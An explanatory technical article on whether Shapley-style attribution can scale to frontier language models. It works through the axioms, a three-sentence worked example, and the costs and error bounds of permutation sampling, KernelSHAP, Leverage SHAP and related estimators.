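# Whether Shapley-Style Attribution Can Scale to Frontier-Size AI Models

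## What a Shapley value is and why it is expensive

Attribution methods divide credit for a machine-learning model's output among the things that produced it. A language model, for example, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. If it answers a question about a contract, an attribution method can assign a number to each clause of the contract, each part of the network, or each training document. Auditors and researchers use these numbers to check whether the answer is based on the right evidence.

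Shapley-style methods divide credit using a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that produce something jointly and must share the proceeds. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in the early 1950s. It is attractive because it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. However, an exact answer generally requires a number of model runs that doubles with each additional item sharing the credit, and even one run takes a lot of computation for frontier models, the largest and most capable at a given time.

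### Players, coalitions and the value function

The n items that share the credit are called players, and any subset of them is a coalition. The value function v gives each coalition S a number v(S). For a language model, one would typically compute v(S) by keeping the players in S, removing or masking the others, running the model, and recording the log-probability of its original answer. Each such evaluation is a model call, usually a single forward pass through the network. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins.

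The definition does not specify what should replace a missing player. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common choices. A baseline value function uses a fixed substitute. An interventional one averages over substitutes drawn without regard to the remaining players, and a conditional one averages over substitutes drawn according to how likely they are given those players. Each choice defines a different game, so the same input can have different Shapley values under each.

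Once v is settled, the rule itself is simple. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value by a random experiment: the players arrive one by one, all orders being equally likely, and each receives its marginal contribution to those already there. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of what player i receives. Written as a sum over coalitions, it is

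φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all coalitions that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. It gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a player's effect on a nearly empty prompt counts as much as its effect on a nearly full one.

Four conditions, or axioms, pin this rule down:

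- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between keeping all the players and keeping none.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of its scores in the two.

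*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) restates the classical result that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Additivity is useful with language models because the log-probability of a fixed answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each score for the whole answer is therefore the sum of the corresponding scores for its tokens, and the same model calls can be used to compute both.

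### Three sentences, worked in full

Consider a prompt with three sentences and the question whether a clinic should postpone Maria's operation. Sentence A says that Maria takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Sentence B says that warfarin is on Maria's medication list. Sentence C says that the clinic postpones operations for anyone on warfarin. The model answers "yes". Let v(S) be the rise in the probability of that answer when the prompt contains only the sentences in S, compared with a prompt that contains none of them. The numbers here are invented for the illustration:

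v(∅) = 0, v(A) = v(B) = 0.2, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 0.2, v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 0.8.

Knowing about the warfarin helps a little by itself, and hearing it twice adds nothing. The clinic's rule is useless until the model knows that Maria takes the drug. Three sentences can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
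| B, A, C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The scores sum to 0.8, as the efficiency property requires. A and B are interchangeable, so they get the same score. Each gets credit only from the orderings in which it comes before the other.

### Leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores

The leave-one-out score of player i is v(N) − v(N without i), the drop in value when only i is removed from the full set. Computing it for all n players takes only n + 1 model calls, far fewer than Shapley values need. In the example, A and B each score 0, because removing either one leaves the other in the prompt, and C scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An auditor who read these scores as a list of the evidence behind the answer would conclude that Maria's medication had no part in it.

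Redundancy of this kind is common wherever several sources repeat a fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a workflow in which clones duplicate the work of three original agents. It reports that every leave-one-out score is zero, while each original agent has a Shapley value of 14/3. Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe a game worth 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any player destroys the whole value, so each player scores 1 and the scores add up to 3, although there is only 1 to share.

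The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The Banzhaf value of sentence A is the average of what A adds to the four coalitions ∅, B, C and BC. Those contributions are 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 0, so the average is 0.25. B gets the same score. C adds 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.45. The three scores sum to 0.95, although the sentences together raised the probability by only 0.8. The Banzhaf value therefore does not satisfy efficiency, but it does satisfy symmetry and the null-player condition. When there are many players, most coalitions contain about half of them, so a Banzhaf value mostly describes a player's effect when about half the prompt is missing.

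In return it is less sensitive to errors in v. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives the largest factor by which errors in the coalition values can carry over into the scores. It measures the error in the coalition values as the length of the vector of all the errors. For 20 players, its formulas give a factor of about 4.6 for leave-one-out, 0.32 for Shapley and 0.002 for Banzhaf. The Shapley value has the smallest factor among the rules that satisfy efficiency and a boundedness condition.

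Shapley and Banzhaf values are both averages, so a score of zero can mean either that a player had no effect or that its positive and negative effects cancelled. Naudot and colleagues describe a three-player game in which every coalition is worth 1 except the empty and the full one, which are worth 0. Each player adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins last. The Banzhaf values are all zero, and so are the Shapley values, because three interchangeable players must split a total of zero.

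### What the players are in a language model

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they credit the input, the training data or the model's internal components. Shapley methods exist for all three.

Parts of the input may be tokens, sentences or whole documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), for instance, treats the documents that a search system retrieves for a question as the players and uses six of them. Internal components may be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, or single neurons. Removing a component means switching off or overwriting its activity during the forward pass. When the players are training examples, removal takes far more computation because a model cannot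 skip an example it has already learned from. By the textbook definition, each evaluation of v requires retraining the model without the missing examples.

### Calls times cost per call

All the methods in this field face the same arithmetic:

total cost = number of model calls × cost of one call.

Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that calling the model usually takes much more compute than the other work, such as averaging or fitting a regression. The number of calls grows with the number of players, and the compute per call grows with the model's parameter count and the length of its context, the text it must process.

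A model's size alone therefore doesn't rule out computing an exact Shapley value. Six retrieved documents form 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, and anyone who can run a model can feasibly run it 64 times. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions, a 302-digit number, which is too many to evaluate on even the smallest model. But the number of coalitions and the compute per call are not always independent. Larger models have more heads and neurons, so attribution to every component involves more coalitions as well as more compute per call. Longer prompts also increase both, because they add tokens to score and each call has more text to process.

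Exact calculation takes 2ⁿ calls, one for each coalition, rather than n!, the number of orders, because many orders pass through the same coalitions. Twenty players have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but only 1,048,576 coalitions, and a program can store each coalition's value and reuse it. Even so, the documentation of shapiq, an open-source library for these computations, gives 5 to 14 players as the feasible range for exact calculation, and 14 players need 16,384 calls.

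### Why a black box needs every coalition

An algorithm that can only submit coalitions and read off their values cannot avoid these calls, however fast it computes, because without them it lacks information it needs. *Local Shapley* (2026), a paper on valuing training data, uses an adversary argument for a related result. If an algorithm never queries some coalition, it cannot distinguish two games that differ only in that coalition's value, so it cannot report the value correctly in both.

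The argument extends to Shapley values because every coalition enters every player's score with a nonzero weight. In the clinic example, suppose an algorithm has queried every coalition except AB. If v(AB) is 0.2, the Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If it is 0.5, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. The other seven coalition values are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot work out from them which answer is right. An algorithm that must be exact for every possible game therefore has to make all 2ⁿ queries.

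An algorithm can avoid querying every coalition when the game has special structure that lets it infer the remaining values. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whichever other features are present, so the algorithm needs only one marginal contribution per feature. A decision tree is a sum of its leaves, and whether an input reaches a given leaf depends on a few conditions about which features are present. With a fixed baseline, each leaf is a small game with a closed-form solution, and by additivity the algorithm can sum these solutions to get the Shapley values for the whole tree.

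The same trick can work with a language model. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources of an AI-written search answer, splits the answer into key points and has a language model score how well each source supports each point. To value a coalition, it takes the highest score among the coalition's sources for each key point and adds these scores together. If three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on one key point, the first two split equally the 0.6 that either could supply, and the first also gets the remaining 0.3, so the Shapley values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With n sources and m key points, this takes at most n × m scoring calls. But the result divides credit for the support scores, and the model that wrote the answer may not have relied on the sources in those proportions.

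### What access to the weights changes

A developer can read its own model's weights, so an algorithm could in principle exploit structure in them. Theoretical results are only partly encouraging. Marzouk and colleagues show that baseline and interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of regression trees. Computing them is NP-hard or worse for tree ensembles that classify by vote and for several simple kinds of neural network, in some cases even with a fixed baseline. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), the problem is #P-hard even for logistic regression, a linear model with one curved function applied to its output. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. These hardness results concern worst cases and, unlike the black-box limit, they rule out a fast general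 algorithm only if P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture holds.

Computing exact Shapley values for small networks is somewhat easier in practice than in the worst case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses neural network verification to bound the value function over whole groups of coalitions at once, and splits a group only where the bounds are loose. On networks trained on tabular data, plain enumeration was faster up to 2²⁰ coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that, while the verification method computed exact values at 2²⁵. On one image classifier with 64 patches as players, the method finished in 34 seconds because the value was constant across many of the 2⁶⁴ coalitions. On three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not produce tight bounds. All of these networks are tiny compared with any current language model.

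Approximation is another way around the black-box limit. With 20 players, the value of a single ten-player coalition has a weight of 1/1,847,560 in each member's score. An exact answer requires that value, but leaving it out barely changes the result if v stays within a moderate range. An estimate from a random sample of coalitions or orders can therefore come close with far fewer calls to v.

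## Estimating Shapley values by sampling permutations

Permutation sampling, the simplest estimate of this kind, runs the random experiment in Shapley's definition a limited number of times and averages the results:

1. Draw a random order of the n players, with every order equally likely.
2. Evaluate the empty coalition.
3. Add the players one at a time in that order. After each addition, run the model and record the change in value as one sample for the player that has just joined.
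4. Repeat with new random orders, then average each player's samples.

In the clinic example, suppose the first two orders are C, A, B and A, C, B. Sentence A adds 0.8 in the first order and 0.2 in the second, B adds nothing in either, and C adds 0 and 0.6. Averaging gives estimates of 0.5, 0 and 0.3, while the true values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The estimates still sum to 0.8 because the changes along any order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

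Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) count n + 1 coalition values for each ordering of n players in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. The empty and full coalitions are the same every time, so each ordering after the first takes n − 1 model calls and yields one sample for every player. Sampling each marginal contribution separately would take two calls per player.

Mann and Shapley used random sampling in 1960 to study voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described a general method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Štrumbelj and Kononenko adapted it to classifier predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). For each sample, they draw a random order and a random substitute input together, then compare the predictions for two inputs that differ only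 in the feature of interest. This averages over both orders and substitutes at once, so they don't have to run the model on many substitutes to estimate the value of a single coalition.

### How many orders guarantee a given error

Suppose a player's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width r. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability that the average of m samples is off by ε or more:

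P(|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε² / r²),

where φ̂ᵢ is the estimate. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, use it to work out how many samples one player needs. An auditor usually wants all n scores to be right at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is off is no more than the sum of the n separate probabilities. Requiring that sum, 2n exp(−2mε² / r²), to be at most δ and solving for m gives

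m ≥ r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires each player's samples to be independent of one another, which they are because each comes from a new random order. Samples for different players within one order depend on each other, but the union bound doesn't require independence.

If v is a probability, a player can add anything from −1 to 1, so r = 2. With 100 players, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4 × ln(4,000) / 0.005, or about 6,600 orders. At 100 calls per order, that is some 660,000 model calls. For other numbers of players, the same r, ε and δ give:

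| Players | Calls for exact values | Orders for the guarantee | Calls for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,794 | 48,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 5,348 | 107,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6,636 | 664,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 8,478 | 8.5 million |

The number of orders grows with the logarithm of n, so the number of calls grows only slightly faster than n. Exact calculation doubles the number of calls with each added player, but with 16 or fewer players it still takes fewer calls than sampling needs to meet the guarantee.

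An error of 0.05 is also large when many players share the credit. If the full prompt raises a probability from 0 to 1, the average Shapley value of 100 players is 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.005, half that average, takes 100 times as many orders, or about 66 million calls.

The formula requires a known r. A log-probability has no lower limit, so r is not finite unless the auditor caps how low the value can go, and a cap changes the game whose Shapley values the auditor is estimating.

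Castro and colleagues avoided needing the range by using the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many samples is approximately normally distributed. Maleki and colleagues object that this approximation becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that its error for a finite number can't be determined without knowing the distribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the same approximation and, assuming the largest possible variance, calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature will keep 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 106,000 samples to guarantee the same accuracy for one score.

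### Why the error falls slowly, and which games are hard

Because the formula contains ε², halving the error takes four times as many orders, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Some samples are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If each sample has standard deviation σ, the sum of m independent errors typically grows as σ√m, and dividing by m gives the average a standard error of σ/√m.

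The size of σ depends on how much a player's effect changes with the players already present. In an additive game, such as a linear model, σ is zero and one order is enough. In the clinic example, sentence A adds 0.8, 0.2 or nothing, depending on which other sentences are already present. Its σ is 0.28, which is larger than its score of 0.2, and it takes 200 orders to reduce the standard error to 0.02.

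Redundancy increases the number of orders needed. Suppose k sentences state the same fact, which is worth w. Whichever is added first adds w, and the others add nothing. Each sentence has a Shapley value of w/k, but it adds w in one order out of k and zero in the rest, so its σ is √(k − 1) times its score. With ten copies, getting the standard error down to 10% of the score takes 900 orders. The arithmetic is the same when k sentences are worth w together but nothing unless all are present, because only the last one added contributes anything.

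Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured the variance for eight kinds of classifier on 23 datasets. The hardest predictions to explain came from a neural network trained to detect whether exactly two features had the value 1, a rule that makes each feature's effect depend on all the others. Classifiers that had learned little needed few samples. Many real predictions also needed far fewer samples than the worst case. On a heart arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, the average variance per feature was about 0.001 for the most demanding classifier, so their formula gives about 66 samples per feature instead of 65,000. Even so, explaining one prediction of a slow classifier took more than an hour on a laptop.

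### Pairing orders with their reverses

Antithetic sampling pairs each random order with its reverse. A player that joins early in one joins late in the other, so when one sample is above the player's Shapley value, the other is often below it. In the clinic example, using an order and its reverse instead of two independent orders halves the variance of the estimate for every sentence.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values if the game has no interactions among three or more players. Suppose two players together add w beyond their separate effects. The player who joins later is credited with w, and the other player joins later in the reversed order, so each averages w/2, which is its Shapley share. If w instead comes from an interaction among three players, the last of them to join is credited with all of it. The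 middle player is last in neither order, so it gets no credit, although its Shapley share is w/3. The clinic example contains such an interaction, because C needs A or B but not both.

The paper also shows that if the players fall into groups that don't interact, every order gives each group's total exactly, and only the division within a group is uncertain. For a prompt made up of unrelated documents, an auditor could therefore get accurate totals for the documents long before the scores of individual sentences become accurate.

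Pairing each permutation with its reverse can also make the estimate less accurate for the same number of calls. In a majority vote among an odd number of players, the player in the middle of the order always casts the deciding vote. The same player is in the middle of the reversed order, so evaluating the reverse takes n more calls and adds no information.

### Stratifying by coalition size

Every coalition size has the same total weight in a Shapley value, but in ordinary permutation sampling, the number of times a player joins a coalition of each size is random. Stratified sampling fixes the number of samples for each size, and can take more at sizes where the player's effect varies most. Fixing these numbers removes the variance due to coalition size, so stratified sampling helps most when a player's effect depends mainly on how many others are present.

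*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling, with the best allocation of samples across strata, never has higher variance than permutation sampling. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017) reports gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. But the best allocation depends on variances that are unknown before sampling.

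With many players, there are also too many strata to sample. Each of n players has n strata, and the version that Mitchell and colleagues tested requires at least 2n² samples, or 2 million for 1,000 players. For this reason, they left it out of their comparisons on datasets with 90 and 107 features.

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) reduces the number of calls to the value function by using the value of each sampled coalition to update the estimates for all players. If the variance within each stratum stays below a fixed constant, its bound on the mean squared error after T calls is of order log n / (T − n log n). For permutation sampling, a comparable assumption about the variance gives an error of order n / T.

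### Spreading the orders out

By chance, a random sample of orders includes some that are nearly alike and misses other kinds. Mitchell and colleagues tried to choose more varied sets. They measure how much two orders differ by counting the pairs of players that appear in opposite sequence. One method, kernel herding, generates 25 random candidates at each step and keeps the one least similar to the orders already chosen. Under certain conditions, its error with m orders falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. Another method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, works similarly but also gives the orders unequal weights.

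Two faster methods represent orders as points on a high-dimensional sphere, where opposite points represent reverse orders. The orthogonal method picks points along perpendicular axes, together with their opposites, so it extends antithetic sampling. The Sobol method uses a Sobol sequence, a standard quasi-Monte Carlo technique for covering a space evenly. None of the four methods runs the model to choose an order.

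Mitchell and colleagues first tested the methods on boosted decision trees for six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, where a specialised algorithm could compute the exact Shapley values. Antithetic sampling had the lowest error of the existing methods on all six. The orthogonal method did about as well as antithetic sampling with few samples and better on all six with more samples. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 features but worse than antithetic sampling on those with 90 and 107. The Sobol method did worse than antithetic sampling on four of the six.

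The ranking changed on an image classifier with 256 image tiles as players. The Sobol method had the lowest estimated error on all eight images, and the other three methods were not significantly better than antithetic sampling.

The same study compares the methods' discrepancy, the part of a worst-case error bound that depends only on the choice of orders. For 1,000 orders of 10 players, discrepancy was 0.027 with antithetic sampling and 0.013 with herding. For 1,000 orders of 200 players, it was 0.027 with antithetic sampling and 0.023 with the orthogonal method. With only 100 orders of 200 players, those two methods were slightly closer, at 0.086 and 0.083. Choosing orders carefully therefore seems to help little when there are many players and few orders, as is usual with a long prompt. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test language tasks, saying that Shapley values are difficult to compute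 and interpret with so many players.

### Stopping an order early

Truncated sampling can reduce the number of calls to v within a permutation. Once the running value comes within a tolerance τ of v(N), the sampler stops and records a marginal contribution of zero for each remaining player.

The saving depends on how the important players combine. Suppose that only 4 of 99 players matter. If any one of them is enough to produce the full value, the sampler can stop once the first arrives, at position 20 on average, and skip most of the order. If all four are necessary, it has to continue until the last arrives, at position 80 on average, and can skip only about a fifth. When removing a player shortens the prompt, the skipped calls have the longest prompts, so the sampler saves a larger share of the compute than of the calls.

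Truncation biases the scores, and drawing more orders doesn't remove the bias. If no player lowers the value, each skipped contribution lies between 0 and τ, so the bias in any score is at most τ. This limit doesn't hold when players can lower the value, because one of the remaining players might add 0.5 and another subtract 0.5, and the sampler would record zero for both.

Stopping as soon as the value stops changing, without comparing it to v(N), is riskier. In the order A, B, C, sentence B adds nothing after A, so the sampler would stop before it reached the clinic's rule. In the orders that begin with C, it would stop after one sentence. Averaged over all six orders, the scores of A, B and C would fall from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 to about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.2.

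### TokenSHAP and the sample sizes used in practice

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) was an early application to large language models. It removes tokens from a prompt, has the model write a complete new response, and measures how similar its wording is to that of the original response. Evaluating each coalition takes more computation than one forward pass because the model has to generate a whole response.

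Horovicz and Goldshmidt say they adapt the sampling method of Castro and colleagues, but their published algorithm doesn't sample permutations. It runs the model on every version of the prompt with one token missing, plus random subsets of the tokens, until it has covered a chosen fraction of all 2ⁿ − 1 subsets. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't. If the algorithm runs all the subsets, each one counts equally, so before a final rescaling the result is almost exactly the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. If it runs only the prompts with one token missing, it ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.

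Sampling a fixed fraction of the subsets also takes twice as many calls with each added token. For 20 tokens, sampling 10% of the subsets takes about 105,000 calls, close to the 107,000 permutation sampling needs for its guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05. For 30 tokens, sampling 10% takes 107 million calls, while permutation sampling needs about 170,000.

The evidence for TokenSHAP's accuracy is weak. In one test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the real words. The gap in average importance between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores can't distinguish inserted words from real ones, so chance alone produced a gap about half the size of TokenSHAP's.

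Samples of actual orders are often small too. In an image test, Mitchell and colleagues drew 100 orders for 256 tiles, which took 25,700 calls and about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. For a value function between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee only that, with 95% probability, all 256 scores are within 0.43 of their true values. The actual errors may be much smaller, and an auditor can estimate them from how much each player's samples vary.

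That estimate is unreliable when a few rare orders account for much of a score. Suppose a sentence lowers the log-probability of the answer by 20 in one in every 200 orders and has no effect in the rest. Its Shapley value is −0.1. A sample of 100 orders has a 61% chance of missing the effect, in which case both the estimated score and its standard error are zero.

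## Regression estimators and the best known error bounds

In permutation sampling, a coalition's value affects only the scores of the player that just joined and the player that joins next, so with 100 players, each model call leaves 98 scores unchanged. Regression estimators fit a single regression model to all the sampled coalition values, so every call affects every score.

### Shapley values as the best additive fit

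Suppose an auditor wants to predict the value of any coalition by adding up fixed scores for its members. The prediction for S is v(∅) plus the scores xᵢ of the players in S. If players interact, no set of scores can be right for every coalition, so the auditor looks for the scores that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ w(S) × (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ xᵢ)², with w(S) = 1 / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)).

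The outer sum covers all coalitions except the empty and full ones, the inner sum covers the players in S, and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The scores must also add up to v(N) − v(∅). Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the solution is the Shapley values.

Musco and Witter give a short proof. The weight w depends only on a coalition's size, so every pair of players occurs together with the same total weight, and the regression equations separate into one formula per player. That formula weights v(S) by (n − |S|) × w(S) if the player belongs to S and by −|S| × w(S) if not. Substituting w gives 1 / (|S| × C(n, |S|)) and −1 / ((n − |S|) × C(n, |S|)). Splitting each marginal contribution in the Shapley formula into its two coalition values gives v(S) the same two weights.

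In the clinic example, all six coalitions have the same weight. The Shapley values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 predict the values of A and B exactly. They overestimate C by 0.4 and AB by 0.2, and underestimate AC and BC by 0.2 each. Changing sentence C's score would shift the predictions for C, AC and BC by the same amount, but their errors of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 sum to zero. The same holds for A and B, so no other scores fit better.

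### How KernelSHAP samples the regression

The full regression still requires the value of every coalition. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, samples coalitions with probability proportional to w(S), runs the model on each, and solves the regression on that sample. It evaluates the empty and full coalitions separately so that the scores add up to the right total.

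This distribution favours very small and very large coalitions. With 100 players, about 20% of the draws contain just one player or all but one, compared with 2% if all sizes were equally likely.

KernelSHAP was hard to analyse because its solution uses the sample twice, in a vector that depends on v and in a matrix that records how often each pair of players occurs together. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, pointed out that the matrix doesn't depend on the model, so one can calculate its expected value exactly. Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses this exact matrix and samples only the vector. The estimate is then a plain average over calls, and its expected value is the true Shapley value.

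Removing KernelSHAP's bias made its estimates worse in a test on a census dataset, repeated 250 times. The original method had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version. The reason can be seen in an additive game, where the original method recovers the scores exactly once it has enough independent coalitions, because its regression fits the sampled coalitions perfectly. The unbiased version still has random error because its exact matrix doesn't match the coalitions in the sample.

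Both versions let an auditor estimate the error from the sample. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that as the sample grows, KernelSHAP's errors approach a normal distribution and shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In an example with four players, their formula for the standard error was accurate at 256 draws. As with permutation sampling, the estimate can be badly wrong if a few rare coalitions account for much of a score.

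### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement, the players the coalition leaves out. This is the regression counterpart of pairing an order with its reverse.

Paired KernelSHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two players. Suppose players i and j together add an amount u beyond their separate effects. Pairing replaces v(S) with the average of v(S) and v(N) − v(N without S). For this interaction, the average is u if S contains both players, u/2 if it contains one, and 0 if it contains neither. An additive model fits these values perfectly by giving each player u/2. Mayer and Wüthrich show that n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are then enough to compute the exact Shapley values, which takes 2n calls to v including the empty and full coalitions.

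The clinic example has a three-way interaction. If the sampler draws A with its complement BC, and B with its complement AC, the regression gives scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The regression gives the correct scores only after the sampler adds the third pair, C and AB, by which point every coalition has been evaluated.

Mayer and Wüthrich also compared paired KernelSHAP with paired permutation sampling in a game with 10 players. One pair of orders gave a more accurate estimate than one pair of coalitions but took ten times as many calls. With the same number of calls, KernelSHAP was more accurate. However, permutation sampling gives exact totals for groups that don't interact with the other players, and KernelSHAP doesn't. In a five-player game where the first two players were independent of the rest, a single pair of orders gave the first player's exact score of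 −0.815, while paired KernelSHAP estimated it as −0.859 from 100 draws.

### Leverage SHAP

Lundberg and Lee chose KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities by intuition. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP derives its probabilities from leverage scores, a standard tool for deciding which rows of a large regression to sample. An observation's leverage is how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by one. If the leverage is close to 1, the other observations contain little information about that point, so a sampler should rarely leave it out.

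Calculating leverage scores normally requires the whole regression matrix, which here has 2ⁿ − 2 rows. Musco and Witter found a closed form, 1 / C(n, |S|), for the leverage of coalition S. With 100 players, a coalition of one player has a leverage of 0.01, and one of 50 players has a leverage of about 10⁻²⁹. There are C(n, |S|) coalitions of size |S|, so the leverages for each size add up to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. The regression reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for the difference between their sampling probabilities and w(S).

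Their guarantee concerns the fit of the regression. With a number of calls proportional to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), and with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the estimated scores over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times that of the true Shapley values. For fixed ε and δ, this grows as n log n. Here ε is a tolerance for the fit, not for the scores themselves. If M is the weighted squared error of the true Shapley values, the guarantee implies that

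Σ (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε × n × M.

The bound on the scores is therefore loose when the additive fit is poor. M is zero in an additive game but can be large when players are redundant. Suppose 100 sentences all state the same fact, and any one of them raises the value from 0 to 1. Each has a Shapley value of 0.01, and n × M is about 4.2. To guarantee a total error of at most 10% of the length of the score vector, ε must be about 0.000024. At δ = 0.05, the term n/(εδ) alone is about 84 million, before multiplying by the constant.

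Musco and Witter measured the misfit M on four tabular datasets with 4 to 12 features and divided it by the part of the weighted variation that the additive model explains. The median ratio was between 0.14 and 0.40, so an additive model fitted most of these predictions fairly well. When they constructed games with larger misfits, the error of every regression method rose, which suggests that the actual error depends on M, not just the proven bound.

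They also compared estimators on eight tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees so they could calculate exact Shapley values. With budgets from 5n to 160n calls, Leverage SHAP had on average 50% of the squared error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library, excluding cases where both were exact. The advantage was smaller with more players. On the four datasets with the most features, the ratio of squared errors averaged about 0.65, so the error itself was only about 20% lower.

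Results for the dataset on which all the methods had most difficulty, called Communities, show where the improvement comes from. With 10n calls, the mean squared errors, as a fraction of the squared length of the true score vector, were:

| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.118 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairing | 0.067 |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP library) | 0.029 |
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 0.026 |
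| Optimised KernelSHAP | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

Pairing reduced the error more than changing the sampling probabilities did. Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of permutation sampling, so it would need roughly half as many calls for the same accuracy, a useful reduction but not one that changes the order of magnitude.

### Using one sample for every score

Regression is not the only way to use each call for all players. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, call the general idea the principle of maximum sample reuse: every sampled coalition should update every player's estimate. Their method, OFA, rests on a rearrangement of the Shapley formula:

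φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ (average v over coalitions of size s that contain i − average v over coalitions of size s − 1 that don't),

where s runs from 1 to n. OFA keeps a running version of each of these averages. When it evaluates a coalition of size s, it updates the "with" average at that size for every member and the "without" average for every other player. It calculates the averages for the smallest and largest sizes exactly, which takes 2n + 2 calls.

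Because OFA stores the averages for each size separately, it can also combine them with other weights, so an auditor could get both Shapley and Banzhaf values from the same model calls. Reweighting ordinary samples can do this too, but the correction factors may be very large. Li and Yu found that, with 24 players, using a sample meant for Banzhaf values to estimate Shapley values could multiply a single marginal contribution by several hundred thousand, which increased the error.

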